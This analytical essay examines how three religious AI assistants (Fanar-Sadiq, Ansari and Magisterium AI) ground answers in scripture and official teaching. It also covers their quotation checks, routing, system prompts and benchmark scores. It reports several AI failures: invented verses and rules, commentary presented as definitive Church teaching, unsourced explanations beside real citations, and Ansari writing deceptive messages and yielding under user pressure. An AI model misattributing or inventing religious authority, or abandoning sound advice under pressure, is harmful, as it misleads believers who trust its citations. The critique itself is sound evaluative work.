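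The verse forbids riba and doesn't mention savings accounts. Many jurists hold that bank interest is riba, but Egypt's Grand Mufti, Muhammad Sayyid Tantawi, ruled in 1989 that the returns on certain savings certificates were permissible. A user therefore needs to know whose ruling they are reading, but the instructions Abbas and colleagues list don't require the model to name the jurist or school. A fatwa can also appear next to a verse under Evidence, although the two have very different standing.

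The instructions also rank the sources of law, with the Qur'an first, followed by sound hadith, scholarly consensus and analogy. Jurists use analogy to extend a rule to a case that the texts don't mention. A model that follows this instruction for a new financial product may produce a ruling that no jurist has given, and that ruling would appear under the same heading as one from a famous manual. Since each retrieved passage already has an author and a category, software could print both beside the tag. Readers could then more easily see that a ruling with no tag may be the model's own.

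The inheritance calculator handles disagreement better than the ruling agent's prompt does. When the schools divide an estate differently, it shows the results side by side, such as the Hanafi and majority divisions. Abbas and colleagues used GPT-5 to check its results against the divisions in fatwas from IslamWeb. By that check, 802 of 883 matched (90.8%), and a second run with a different setup gave 84.5%.

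The zakat calculator applies one scholarly opinion about who owes zakat. People owe it only if their wealth reaches a threshold, which the program sets at the value of 85 grams of gold or 595 grams of silver, whichever is lower. Abbas and colleagues follow the view that the lower figure helps the poor by making more people liable. The choice affects many people because silver is so much cheaper. Someone with savings between the two values owes 2.5% by this calculation but nothing according to scholars who use gold. Although the arithmetic is exact, the result depends on this interpretation, so the calculator ought to show it to the user.

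### Checking the verses a model writes itself

The lookup protects only the verses that pass through it. A model explaining a ruling can also write a verse from memory, so Fanar checks generated text too. *Fanar 2.0* mentions markers around Qur'anic text and a check on the finished answer that combines pattern detection, fuzzy matching and reference verification. Presumably the first finds passages that look like quotations, the second compares them with stored verses while tolerating small differences, and the third confirms the surah and verse number.

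*Fanar 2.0* gives two accounts of how the platform handles a faulty quotation. In the section on Fanar-Sadiq, software replaces the quotation with the correct verse. In the section on the program that coordinates the platform, the platform intercepts the answer and sends a safe response instead. The two accounts are consistent if Fanar repairs a quotation that closely resembles a real verse and withholds the answer when no verse matches.

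If a model wrote that God "permitted trade and discouraged riba", software could easily restore Quran 2:275, but it would have nothing to restore if the model invented a verse about bank deposits. Most of the false quotations in IslamicEval likewise have no verse to restore. Even a good repair fixes only the quotation. Having written "discouraged", the model might go on to say that interest is merely undesirable, and that sentence would remain after software corrected the verse.

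Abbas and colleagues credit the quotation check with reducing errors, but they do not report testing it separately. The section on Fanar-Sadiq in *Fanar 2.0* gives one worked example and no error rate. A suitable test would run the check on genuine verses, verses with a changed word and invented verses, and count how often it missed an error, damaged a correct quotation or "repaired" an invented verse. Data from the IslamicEval competition contain material of this kind, and Hamdy Mubarak, who worked on Fanar-Sadiq, helped to organise the competition.

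Hadith quotations have less protection. Abbas and colleagues list stronger checking of them as future work. *Fanar 2.0* describes an agent that searches more than 51,000 hadiths and verifies their wording by matching sequences of text. But that agent handles questions about hadith, so it may never check a hadith that the ruling agent quotes from memory.

### When a question takes the wrong path

A question sent to the wrong agent can lose the protection it needed. Abbas and colleagues give the example of a calculation that goes to the ruling agent. The language model then does the arithmetic itself, and the user gets a fluent explanation in which the shares of an estate may not add up.

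Other routing mistakes affect the layers directly. If the question about savings interest went to the general knowledge program, the answer would still draw on retrieved documents, but the model would have no instruction to separate the ruling from the evidence. If it went to the verse lookup, the user might get only 2:275 and take it as a complete answer about their savings. If a request for a verse's text went to the interpretation agent, the user would get prose written by a model, and the wording of any verse in it would depend on the untested quotation check. Sending a request for an explanation to the verse lookup is fairly harmless, because the user can see that the explanation is missing.

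The backup method runs only when the main classifier fails or reports low confidence, so it doesn't catch errors the classifier makes confidently. Abbas and colleagues don't show which types the classifier confuses, so it isn't clear how many of the 69 errors were serious. If the same error rate applied to all 1.9 million uses, roughly 190,000 would have taken the wrong path.

Some Islamic questions are not sorted into the nine types because the classifier that separates Islamic questions from others misses them. In a test on 1,716 Arabic queries, it found 92.4% of the Islamic ones. The other 7.6% would go to a general assistant with no ruling agent or verse lookup. *Fanar 2.0* describes the quotation check as part of the platform's screening of generated text, so the check may still cover these answers.

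### What IslamicFaithQA asks

Fanar-Sadiq's best result is on IslamicFaithQA, a set of 3,810 questions in Arabic and English built by Bhatia and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Fanar-Sadiq. They drew on three existing collections and, where these had difficulty ratings, kept only the hardest questions. GPT-4.1 then rewrote each as a short question with one short answer and no multiple-choice options. GPT-4.1 also grades the responses, and on a sample of 200 its grades agreed with human ones 79% of the time.

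The reference answers are weak on attribution because GPT-4.1 had to supply a source from memory whenever the original question and answer didn't name one. The prompt gave it a question with the correct option and asked it to add the verse, hadith or consensus behind the answer. The published human annotation figures cover the difficulty and topic of the questions, not these sources.

Disputed rulings are also hard to keep out of such a test. The sample answer in the prompt is that Muslims must repeat their ritual washing after eating camel meat, with a citation to a hadith in Sahih Muslim. The hadith is genuine, but the ruling is Hanbali, and the other three Sunni schools generally don't require the washing. A correct Maliki answer would lose marks on a question like this. Another published question is about the main objective of training oneself to love doing good. The expected answer is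 true happiness, and a model that answered good habits, better character and divine reward got no credit. The expected answer looks like one writer's unattributed opinion.

### Searching the Qur'an more than once

IslamicFaithQA also supplied the questions for Bhatia and colleagues' comparison of single and repeated searches. In the single-search version, the model receives the five verses closest in meaning to the question. In the repeated-search version, which they call *agentic* retrieval, the model has four tools, which let it search the whole Qur'an, search within one surah, look up facts about a surah or read a particular verse.

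| Model | No retrieval | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.85% | 38.85% | 48.90% |
| Fanar-2-27B | 48.65% | 51.50% | 57.30% |

The small Qwen model scored 17 points higher with one search, but about nine of those points came from extra training on Islamic material, which had already raised its score to 30.83% without retrieval. Fanar-2-27B had no such training between the tests, so its smaller gains are better evidence of what searching adds. With repeated searching, Qwen made an average of six tool calls per question and took 3.45 seconds instead of 0.52.

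One of the questions is when the time for the dawn prayer begins. After one search, Qwen answered that it begins at dawn and wrongly explained this as sunrise. With repeated searches, it correctly answered "true dawn", when the light becomes distinct from the night, and cited Qur'an 2:187. That verse allows people to eat and drink during the nights of Ramadan until the white thread of dawn is distinct from the black. It sets the start of the daily fast and doesn't mention the prayer. Jurists apply the same dawn to both, so the answer is right, but that step is commentary, and Qwen cited only scripture. The grader marked the answer correct. Bhatia and colleagues warn that models with tools can produce misleading citations.

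### What Fanar-Sadiq's scores measure

Abbas and colleagues tested the complete system on five sets of questions. Three are multiple choice. The other two have open answers, which GPT-4.1 again graded.

| Test | Fanar-Sadiq | Fanar-2-27B alone | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IslamicFaithQA | 65.4% | 48.2% | 51.2% | 56.6% |
| FatwaQA (rulings, many on finance) | 65.1% | 44.5% | 63.6% | 67.0% |
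| PalmX (Islamic culture) | 85.5% | 72.5% | 82.3% | 84.4% |
| IslamTrust (ethics) | 94.2% | 83.2% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| QIAS (inheritance) | 72.2% | 63.5% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Average | 76.5% | 62.4% | 77.1% | 79.6% |

Fanar-Sadiq scored almost nine points higher than Gemini 3 Pro on IslamicFaithQA, but the comparison favored it because it could look things up while the other models answered from memory. The companies behind those models have also since released stronger ones. The comparison with Fanar-2-27B alone is more informative. Fanar-Sadiq beats that model on all five tests, by 17 points on IslamicFaithQA and 21 on FatwaQA, so the added parts evidently help the system give correct answers.

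The scores don't show which parts of the system help. Inheritance questions make up 26.4% of IslamicFaithQA and Qur'anic studies only 9.4%, so exact quotation can explain at most a small share of the gain. The calculator isn't an obvious explanation either, since Fanar-Sadiq does much worse than Gemini on QIAS. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the system may calculate the right shares and then match them to the wrong option. The comparison may also cover only the Arabic half of IslamicFaithQA, because the scores for Fanar-2-27B and ALLaM are identical to the Arabic-only scores in Bhatia and colleagues.

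None of the five tests scores whether an answer labels which parts are source text, commentary or the model's own invention. An answer that says the Qur'an forbids interest on savings accounts could get the same mark as one that quotes the verse and names the jurist who applied it to banks. On FatwaQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored slightly higher than Fanar-Sadiq without retrieving any sources. The best argument for Fanar-Sadiq is that its users can check where an answer came from, and these tests don't measure how well they can do that.

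User ratings don't establish how reliable the citations are. People rated only about one use in 300, and they liked 77.4% of the 6,441 answers they rated, but someone can like an answer without opening any of its references. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that citations may be incomplete. They report neither citation recall nor citation precision, so there is no published estimate of how often a ruling appears without a source or with one that doesn't support it.

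## Ansari: an assistant told to assert only what it can retrieve

Fanar-Sadiq sends each type of question to a separate program. Ansari, another Islamic assistant, gives one language model four search tools and tells it to base its religious claims on what they return. The paper *Ansari* (Kadous, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) calls the document collection "the boundary of assertion". Ansari has been online since June 2023, and by March 2026 it had handled more than 140,000 conversations in over 25 languages on its website, in phone apps and on WhatsApp.

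The rule is meant to prevent errors like one that ChatGPT was still making in mid-2025. It told users that washing the knees was a preferred step in the ritual washing before prayer, although no verse, hadith or school of law mentions this. An assistant following the rule would not have made this claim, because it would have found no source for it.

Ansari's first version had no search and relied on its standing instructions, or system prompt. The second, from about October 2024, could search the Qur'an, hadith and a legal encyclopedia. The third and current version adds Qur'an commentary and more exact citations. In MuslimMatters' *Faith and Algorithms* (2025), Abdus-Sami Hoda compares adding search to an open-book test and writes that it drastically reduced inaccuracies, but gives no figures.

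### Four search tools

People have asked Ansari, for example, what to do about anaesthesia while fasting. The model receives such a question along with descriptions of its tools, and either answers at once or requests a search. Software runs the search and returns passages. The model can then search again, up to ten searches per question and no more than three in a row with the same tool. When it reaches the limit, it has to write the best answer it can from what it has gathered.

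| Tool | What it returns | Share of conversations using it |
|---|---|---|
| Qur'an | Arabic text and translation, with the verse number | 51.6% |
| Hadith | Text with its collection, number and grade of reliability | 43.8% |
| Legal encyclopedia | Passages from a work of about 18,000 pages | 34.1% |
| Qur'an commentary | Explanations linked to particular verses | 3.2% |

*The shares come from a sample of 22,081 conversations.*

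The first two tools return primary text and the other two return commentary, so passages are sorted by layer before the model receives them. Software could therefore print the right label beside each citation. The label on a legal passage would also need to name the jurist or school, because the encyclopedia reports the views of many jurists. The encyclopedia appears to be the Kuwaiti one used for FiqhQA.

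Ansari relies on outside services for its searches, so an error in a service's text could reach the user with a correct-looking reference. According to the Ansari Project's description of an older version, a separate program runs a single search and shows the raw result without involving the model. A developer could use it to compare an answer with the passages behind it and find claims that aren't in them. The project's code is public, so outsiders could do the same.

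### Rules in code and rules in the prompt

Kadous and colleagues want authenticity to be a structural property of the system. Only part of the rule is in the code, however.

| Rule | What applies it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after a set number of searches | Code | The right passage may not have turned up yet |
| Return references with each passage | Code | The outside service may have the wrong text or reference |
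| Search before answering | The model's own decision | The model may answer from memory |
| Cite the Qur'an, hadith and encyclopedia only from search results | System prompt | The model may write a citation from memory |
| Never credit a scholar without specific evidence | System prompt | The model may name a scholar anyway, or keep the claim and drop the name |

Kadous and colleagues write that a model with retrieval "can cite only what it has retrieved". That would be true if software rejected every other citation, but they describe no such check on the finished answer.

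The passages reach the model as document blocks with citations switched on. This sounds like Anthropic's citation feature, which copies quotations from the source text by position, and Ansari ran on Claude for a time. It now runs on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Kadous and colleagues don't explain whether software still copies the quotations or Gemini writes them.

The rule about scholars could also lead the assistant to present a scholar's view as its own. Suppose the model has learned in training how the medieval commentator Ibn Kathir explained a verse, but no search has returned his explanation. It can search again or leave the explanation out. It can also give the explanation without naming him, which avoids a misattribution and obeys the rule as worded. An instruction that required evidence for the explanation itself would prevent this.

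### The system prompt as editorial policy

The prompt also places Ansari in the Sunni tradition and tells the model to emphasise consensus, present the main positions objectively and avoid declaring one legitimate position correct. It requires direct evidence for any answer about what is obligatory or forbidden. If a user is in a mental-health crisis, the model must give helpline numbers before anything else.

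Kadous and colleagues describe the prompt as a theological document as much as a technical one. The instruction not to promote minority opinions as mainstream shows why, because whoever writes or applies it has to choose whether to count schools or followers. The Hanafi ruling that a widow can marry without a guardian is a minority opinion among the schools, but the Hanafi school is usually thought to have the most followers, so its ruling is hardly marginal by that count.

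Ansari's developers publish the prompt, so scholars can read the policy and object to it. They still have to check each answer to find out whether the model followed the policy.

### Explaining verses without the commentary

The model searched the Qur'an in about 16 times as many conversations as it searched the commentary. In at least 48.4% of all conversations, it searched the Qur'an but not the commentary. This minimum assumes that it also searched the Qur'an in every conversation where it searched the commentary.

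The legal encyclopedia can fill some of this gap, because jurists explain verses when they derive rulings from them. But even if every encyclopedia search fell in these conversations, at least 14.3% of the sample, or more than 3,100 conversations, would still have a Qur'an search and no search of either commentary source.

Many of these conversations may be sound. Some people want only the text of a verse, and a hadith can explain a verse. The sample may also include conversations from before the third version, when there was no commentary to search, in which case 3.2% is too low for the current system.

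Kadous and colleagues haven't published an analysis of where Ansari's explanations come from, so the rest is inference. If a user asks what a verse means and the model searches only the Qur'an, the explanation must come from the wording of the translation or from the model's training. It might accurately repeat a famous commentator or be the model's own reading. Unless the answer makes the source clear, the user sees a verified verse followed by an explanation of unknown origin, much as in BuddhaBot-Plus.

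About 65% of Ansari's answers cite primary sources. Some of the others may not need to, because people also greet Ansari, give feedback, ask for help with quizzes and lesson plans, or look for comfort in grief. The figure doesn't measure how many explanations have a source, since an answer can cite a verse and leave its interpretation unsourced.

In a comment under the MuslimMatters article, Amer Rizvi describes asking Ansari about a hadith, found in the collections of al-Bukhari and Muslim, that God created Adam sixty cubits tall, or about 90 feet. According to Rizvi, Ansari insisted that the hadith was authentic and suggested that the early earth might have had different gravity. If this one user's account is accurate, Ansari added its own extrapolation about physics to a genuine hadith, and a check of the citation would have found nothing wrong.

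### What searching did for legal questions

IslamicLegalBench, the test of classical Islamic law, reports results from its own evaluation of Ansari. Ansari used Gemini 3.1 Pro at the time, so the scores are for an earlier configuration.

| Result | Ansari | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 64.5% | 67.7% | 65.6% |
| Correct, low difficulty | 78.4% | 76.5% | 74.4% |
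| Correct, moderate difficulty | 43.6% | 54.0% | 45.7% |
| Correct, high difficulty | 59.4% | 64.6% | 67.4% |
| Hallucinated | 21.4% | 21.3% | 19.2% |
| Refused | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| False premises challenged | 96.1% | 82.4% | 92.2% |

*The difficulty rows for GPT-5 and Claude are averages of the task scores published by Elmahjub and colleagues.*

Ansari's hallucination rate of 21.4% is practically the same as GPT-5's and slightly higher than Claude's. Both of those models answered from memory, so Ansari's searches brought no overall advantage. Just over half of the 21.4% consists of wrong answers, which the test counts as hallucinations, and the rest consists of partly correct answers with something invented in them, so the figure doesn't measure how often Ansari invented scripture.

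Ansari did worst on questions of moderate difficulty. Kadous and colleagues attribute this to "nuanced juristic reasoning rather than retrieval". Elmahjub and colleagues give almost the opposite explanation, a lack of exact textual knowledge. Search should supply that knowledge if it covers the book, but Ansari cannot search classical law books directly, and an encyclopedia's summary may not match the list in a particular manual.

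The low refusal rate suggests that Ansari doesn't follow the rule on assertion very strictly. An assistant limited to four collections should often have had to say it couldn't find the relevant page, but Ansari almost never refused and still got most answers right. Although some of the facts may be in the encyclopedia, the model probably supplied many from memory, which helps its test score but breaks the rule.

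Ansari did best on false premises, challenging 49 of 51 (96.1%). GPT-5 challenged 42, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each challenged 47 without searching, so a good model can catch nearly all of them alone. An earlier version of Ansari that ran on Claude answered slightly more questions correctly (66.9%) but accepted more false premises. Since changing the model made a difference, the 96.1% can't be due to search alone. Elmahjub and colleagues didn't test Gemini 3.1 Pro without Ansari's tools, which would have shown how much the tools contributed.

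### Broad knowledge and a lean towards the Shafi'i school

In May 2026 Ansari led the public leaderboard of IslamicMMLU, a multiple-choice test of Islamic knowledge, with an average of 94.2%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 93.8%. Kadous and colleagues themselves say that such a small lead is not lasting proof of superiority. Abdelaal and colleagues, who created the test, discourage using its results to market AI systems as authoritative religious advisers.

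Ansari's lead over Gemini comes mainly from hadith, where it scored 95.8% and Gemini 93.0%. Many of the hadith questions are about which collection a report belongs to or how reliable it is, and Ansari's hadith search returns both facts with each result. Both systems scored above 99% on the Qur'an. On law, Ansari scored 87.2% and Gemini 89.1%, although Ansari has an encyclopedia of law to consult.

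Ansari also leaned towards the Shafi'i school on the questions where each of the four answers is a valid ruling from a different school. Kadous and colleagues give no figure for the lean, and its cause is unclear. Gemini 3 Flash chose the schools almost equally often in Abdelaal and colleagues' tests, so the lean may come from something Ansari adds, perhaps the passages it retrieves. But Ansari's entry may have used a different Gemini model with its own lean.

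The lean is hard to avoid on a multiple-choice test, because a system that must choose one answer can't present several positions, as Ansari's prompt requires. In ordinary conversation the model can name all four schools, so the lean matters mainly when it gives a single ruling.

### JaleesBench counts citations without checking them

Waleed Kadous, who leads Ansari, is also the first author of *JaleesBench* (Kadous and Olsen, 2026), a test of how AI advice affects religious users. It contains 140 personal dilemmas based on a thirteenth-century collection of verses and hadith about virtues and vices. In one, the user wants to tell the team what a colleague who takes credit for their work is "really like", which calls for advice on backbiting. After the first answer, the user pushes back, for example by insisting or by asking the assistant to leave religion out. Two AI judges rate the advice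 from −1 (harmful) to +1.

A secondary measure was whether each system's first answer cited a specific verse or hadith, as judged by a language model. On dilemmas that didn't mention Islam, Ansari cited one 97% of the time, while the seven general models did so 0–4% of the time, averaging about 2%. When the general models were told that the user was a practising Muslim, their rates on the same dilemmas rose to 64–98%. They evidently could cite scripture but didn't treat the user as wanting it by default, whereas Ansari treats the user as a Muslim.

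The check only detects whether a citation is present. An invented hadith with a believable number would count, and so would a real but irrelevant verse. The 97% therefore doesn't show that Ansari's citations are authentic, or that the general models invent theirs. It is higher than the 65% from real use, probably because every dilemma asks for moral advice and many real messages don't.

One dilemma shows the limits of counting citations. A user wants to reconcile two brothers by falsely telling each that the other said affectionate things. Ansari cited a genuine hadith that permits a benevolent untruth to make peace, called the plan "highly praised" and wrote the false messages. The judges gave this response the lowest rating, and Kadous and Olsen call it a misapplied text. But Muslim scholars have long disagreed about whether the hadith permits outright falsehood or only careful wording,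 so some would side with Ansari. A well-labelled answer would have quoted the hadith and identified whose reading allows the plan. Kadous and Olsen acknowledge that scholars haven't yet formally reviewed the test.

JaleesBench also allows a rough comparison of search and instructions. Ansari scored 0.48 after the user pushed back, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model it runs on, scored −0.26 on its own. But when Kadous and Olsen gave both a one-page guide to good companionship, Gemini scored 0.70 and Ansari 0.66. Ansari kept better to exact rulings on some ritual matters, while Gemini gave in to pressure a little less often. A page of instructions, without any search, could therefore provide most of Ansari's advantage in giving advice.

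When users insisted, Ansari's rating fell by 0.60 and Gemini's by 0.59, so Ansari's original prompt had not made the model steadier. A new instruction not to withdraw sound advice under pressure raised Ansari's overall score from 0.48 to 0.84. These ratings concern advice, but the sourcing rules are in the same prompt, and neither paper tests whether those rules hold when a user keeps demanding a hadith that the search can't find.

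### What Ansari's developers learned

Kadous and colleagues conclude that grounding is necessary but not sufficient. Their strongest evidence for grounding is a trial during Ramadan in which people rated Ansari's answers to 34 questions and found no hallucinations. They rightly warn that the sample is small, since a system that hallucinated in 8% of its answers would still have about a one in 17 chance of answering all 34 without a hallucination. Ansari also scored 80% and 78% on two exams from Dar ul Qasim, an Islamic institute in Chicago, without seeing the course materials.

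Users left 1,914 feedback entries, of which 85.5% were positive. The most common complaints were that Ansari got stuck in loops, gave wrong answers or didn't answer the question. It also gave the previous year's dates for Ramadan. Searching old texts doesn't help with this year's calendar, and Kadous and colleagues suggest getting such facts from outside the model.

They regard Ansari as an aid to understanding, not a replacement for a scholar or a community, but they don't think engineering can fully prevent users from treating a fluent machine as an authority. They also worry that the underlying models acquire broadly Western values in training, without the community that would normally shape a believer's judgement, and they think a system prompt only partly makes up for this.

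Their tests also provide little evidence about long conversations or about how faithfully Ansari works across languages. The Qur'an search supplies Arabic and English, but people write to Ansari in more than 25 languages, so a user who asks in Malay may get a correct verse number beside a translation that the model wrote itself.

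## Magisterium AI: official teaching mixed with scholars' opinions

Magisterium AI, a Catholic answer service, draws on one large collection that holds both official Church documents and the works of theologians, whereas Ansari has separate search tools for scripture and commentary. Longbeard, Canadian entrepreneur Matthew Harvey Sanders's private company, launched the service in July 2023. Unlike Father Justin, it doesn't pose as a priest, but its name suggests that its answers are official, since *magisterium* is the Latin word for both the Church's authority to teach and the body of its teaching.

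The most detailed study is *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (2025) by Kenny Ang, a theologian at the Pontifical University of the Holy Cross in Rome. Ang used confidential material from Longbeard, including its investor presentation and more than 350 user comments. Ang thanks Sanders for this access and for feedback on an earlier version, and declares no conflict of interest. The article criticises the system in several places, but readers can't check what it takes from the confidential material.

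The collection grew from 3,600 documents in September 2023 to 26,323 on 28 April 2025, by which time about 510,000 people had used the service. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) put the collection at 27,000 documents that July. Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot* (2024) reported more than 5,700 official documents and more than 2,300 works of theology and philosophy in April 2024. An undated copy of Longbeard's homepage lists 25,115 official documents, plus 4,344 scholarly works that users can reach in a "Scholarly Mode". Together these exceed the July 2025 total, so the homepage figures are probably later.

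Each answer links to the documents it cites. Sanders told a conference in Rome that he had wanted to fix ChatGPT's failure to show where its answers came from. He has also compared Magisterium AI to a card catalogue, according to Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT*. The comparison is incomplete, because a card catalogue names the author of every book and doesn't write sentences about what the Church teaches.

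### Official documents differ in authority

For a Catholic assistant, official documents are the primary text and theologians' works are commentary. But official documents don't all bind Catholics in the same way. The table simplifies Ang's account of their degrees of authority and adds some examples.

| Kind of statement | Example | What the Church asks of Catholics |
|---|---|---|
| Dogma that a pope or council has solemnly defined | The Assumption of Mary, defined in 1950 | Assent of faith |
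| Other teaching that Catholics must hold definitively | Only men can be priests | Firm acceptance |
| Official teaching that isn't definitive | Much of what popes write in encyclicals | "Religious submission of the intellect and will" |
| A theologian's argument | A journal article | No obligation |

A sentence that begins "The Church teaches" could be based on any of the first three or, in a poorly designed system, on the fourth. The link beside the sentence looks the same in every case.

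Labelling each document with a rank would help, but some documents contain statements of several ranks. As Ang explains, a text that defines a dogma may include supporting arguments that are not part of the definition. The Second Vatican Council was a solemn gathering of the world's bishops, yet its documents define no new dogmas. To weigh ordinary teaching, theologians look at the kind of document, how often the Church has repeated the teaching and how it is phrased. Software can easily store the kind of document, but assessing repetition requires comparing many documents, and assessing phrasing requires judgement.

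One user asked Longbeard to leave out informal sources such as the interviews popes give on planes. Ang disagrees and argues that the content of a statement determines its rank, and that a pope could in principle define a dogma at an in-flight press conference. Even so, a reader would want to know that a sentence came from an interview.

### The claim that it "doesn't hallucinate"

At the launch, Sanders said that Magisterium AI "doesn't hallucinate (make stuff up)" and that its citations showed where answers came from. Journalists tested it soon afterwards, when it had only 456 documents. The Pillar's *theology and the machine* compares its answers to seven theology questions with those of Angela Franks, a seminary professor, who won 6–1.5. Timothy Olson, a working canon lawyer, beat it 4–0 on four questions of canon law, the Church's legal system.

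The scores mean little, because the journalists admitted that they were rooting for the humans, decided ties in their favour and rewarded a good joke. The system's individual mistakes are more useful. It said that vicarious power is exercised in the name of the pope, although a vicar general exercises it in the name of a diocesan bishop. It also said that any valid marriage requires a Catholic ceremony, although the Church recognises marriages between non-Catholics that had no such ceremony.

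Magisterium AI was asked whether an unmarried woman of 40 could become a deacon. It answered that she could if she accepted celibacy, because the Code of Canon Law set no restriction by gender. Canon 1024 of the Code allows only a baptised man to receive ordination validly, and the Code was in the system's collection. The system had apparently found a rule on unmarried candidates that didn't mention gender and concluded that no other rule did. A retrieved passage can't show what the rest of a document leaves out. The answer ended by saying that the available sources had no precise answer, which would have been a better reply on its own.

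The Pillar reports that the system gave three to five references for each question, so these errors came with citations. Sanders may have meant only that the system wouldn't invent documents, but a user who read "doesn't hallucinate" would reasonably have expected it not to invent rules either.

In one case, the system was clearer than Franks, the expert, about whether the Church had an official teaching. Asked whether dogs can go to heaven, it replied that the Church has no definitive teaching on the matter. Franks answered, "Sure, if God wants them to," and gave her own reasons. The Pillar awarded her the point, but a reader who wanted to know the Church's position learned more from the system. Franks was much better on how Jesus saves people. She explained that theologians disagree and summarised the views of Anselm, Aquinas, Hans Urs von Balthasar and Joseph Ratzinger, while the system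 gave a single account without naming anyone.

By April 2024 Sanders was claiming only that his team had greatly reduced hallucinations. Catholic News Service raised a different kind of error with him: the system had answered "no" when asked whether a priest can bless people in a same-sex relationship, though the Vatican had recently allowed priests to judge when such a blessing was suitable. The Vatican had ruled against blessing same-sex unions in 2021, so the system may have relied on a genuine but outdated document. Sanders replied that people should talk to a human being if an answer seems imperfect. That is sensible advice, but anyone who had missed the new guidance would have seen nothing wrong with this answer.

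In November 2025 the ethicist Lily Abadal wrote in Public Discourse that she had asked Magisterium AI whether it could give false answers. It replied that it could, and that it might misrepresent Church teaching. She points out that a curated collection doesn't change the underlying language model, which learned to write from a vast amount of general text. Longbeard's marketing has nevertheless become bolder again. In a 2026 post about a teachers' conference, Longbeard promised "absolute fidelity" from a system trained only on "authoritative Church documents". But the system's Scholarly Mode contains works by theologians, and Ang found that an answer about the 2024 film *Conclave* came largely from a web search.

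### What the system said about women deacons

Deacons are the lowest rank of ordained Catholic clergy, below priests and bishops. Phyllis Zagano, a scholar at Hofstra University, has argued for decades that the Church can ordain women as deacons, and she sat on a commission that Pope Francis set up in 2016 to study the question. In a November 2025 column for Religion News Service, *The dangers of letting AI represent Catholic teaching*, she described testing Magisterium AI by asking it three times what the Church teaches about women deacons.

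Zagano considers four of its claims wrong or at least disputed. Church documents support her on some points more than on others.

| Claim by Magisterium AI | Zagano's objection | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deacons represent Christ the head, as priests and bishops do | They represent Christ the servant | Since 2009, canon 1009 has reserved acting in the person of Christ the head to bishops and priests |
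| No woman was ever sacramentally ordained a deacon | This is "against all evidence" | Ancient rites for ordaining women deacons survive, but scholars disagree over whether they were equivalent to the men's |
| A Vatican synod's final document speaks only of non-ordained ministries for women | The synod's discussion was about ordination | The 2024 document leaves women's access to "diaconal ministry" open and doesn't add "non-ordained" |
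| The Church "definitively teaches" that women cannot be deacons | The question isn't closed | Canon 1024 excludes women, but a canon can state the present law without settling the doctrine |

The system cited two recent articles from an academic journal that Zagano calls conservative but doesn't name. If the articles argue that women can't be deacons, they are commentary by identifiable scholars, and an assistant could fairly attribute the argument to them. Magisterium AI instead gave the conclusion as the Church's own, presenting commentary as the primary text. The word "definitively" makes this worse because Catholics use it for a particular degree of authority. Zagano also objects that the system seemed to apply papal statements about women priests to deacons. The ban on women priests does have definitive rank, so confusing the two questions would produce this error.

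Those who oppose ordaining women as deacons have a strong case. Canon 1024 clearly rules it out, the Church ordains no women, and many theologians hold that the three grades of holy orders form one sacrament, so a person who can't receive one can't receive the others. In December 2025, a few weeks after Zagano's column, the Vatican published the conclusions of a second commission. The commission opposed admitting women to the diaconate as a grade of holy orders, but said it could not yet give a definitive judgement like the one on the priesthood. So Magisterium AI was right that women can't currently become deacons, and its view of the doctrine resembled the commission's, but it was wrong about how settled that view is. In 2023 it had also misstated the law, telling The Pillar that a woman could become a deacon.

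Zagano suspects that the programmers and their software look for documents they like. Her test can't show that, because the search could have produced the same result without anyone's preference. Official texts contain little about women deacons, while an article on the subject closely resembles the question and would rank high in a search. She asked three times, which showed that the answer was stable but not what produced it. She also faults the system for overlooking a woman whom the Greek Orthodox Church ordained as a deacon in Zimbabwe in 2024, but that complaint is weaker because her question was about Catholic teaching. She found that the system presented Catholic teaching on COVID-19 vaccines and homosexuality plainly.

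Abadal's essay appeared before Zagano's column, and Sanders (2025) replied to it in *In Defense of Catholic AI*. Sanders argues that Catholics who abandon such tools would leave a vital mission field to "relativist technologies". This is a reason to build a Catholic assistant, but it doesn't bear on whether the assistant should attribute an argument from a journal to the Church.

### The abbots who ordained monks

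Ang put three difficult questions to Magisterium AI in January 2025 and compared its answers with those of other systems. The first was how Pope Francis's remark that all religions are paths to God fits with earlier documents on the Catholic Church as the one true religion. The second was how the Church's current rejection of the death penalty fits with Aquinas's defence of it. Magisterium AI's answers drew on the context of the pope's remark and the development of doctrine. Ang found both answers thoughtful, and the second comparable to ChatGPT's but better organised.

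Ang's question about the death penalty cited the first part of Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, but the passage is in the second half of the second part. None of the answers, as Ang excerpts them, corrects the reference. A user who gives a wrong citation can therefore come away thinking the system accepted it.

The third question was about ordination. Canon 1012 makes a consecrated bishop the minister of ordination, but three popes gave this power to abbots who were only priests:

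- in 1400 Boniface IX allowed the abbot of St Osyth in Essex to ordain deacons and priests;
- in 1427 Martin V allowed the abbot of Altzelle in Saxony to confer all orders on his monks for five years;
- in 1489 Innocent VIII allowed the abbot of Cîteaux in France to ordain his monks as deacons.

Ang asked who has the power to ordain, given these cases. Magisterium AI answered that bishops ordain as a rule and that popes have made exceptions, often to serve the practical and pastoral needs of monasteries. Ang calls this explanation of the exceptions "reasonable and plausible" but notes that it had no source. The answer cited only the Code of Canon Law, for canon 1012, which Ang had quoted in the question. That canon doesn't mention abbots, monasteries or exceptions.

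The answer therefore combined a canon, three historical cases that the user had supplied, and an explanation of unknown origin. Ang finds the conclusion consistent with that of Charles Journet, the twentieth-century theologian whose book lists the three cases. If the explanation came from Journet or another scholar, naming the scholar would have let readers identify it as commentary and look it up. Otherwise the model made it up. A reader who clicked on the reference would find a real canon that supports the answer's first sentence and might assume that the rest was equally well founded.

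The explanation may also be wrong in at least one case. Boniface IX withdrew the privilege of St Osyth in 1403, after the bishop of London complained that it infringed his rights. The monks evidently had a bishop within reach, and the abbey may have wanted the privilege mainly to be independent of him. Ang could have checked the explanation if it had come with a source.

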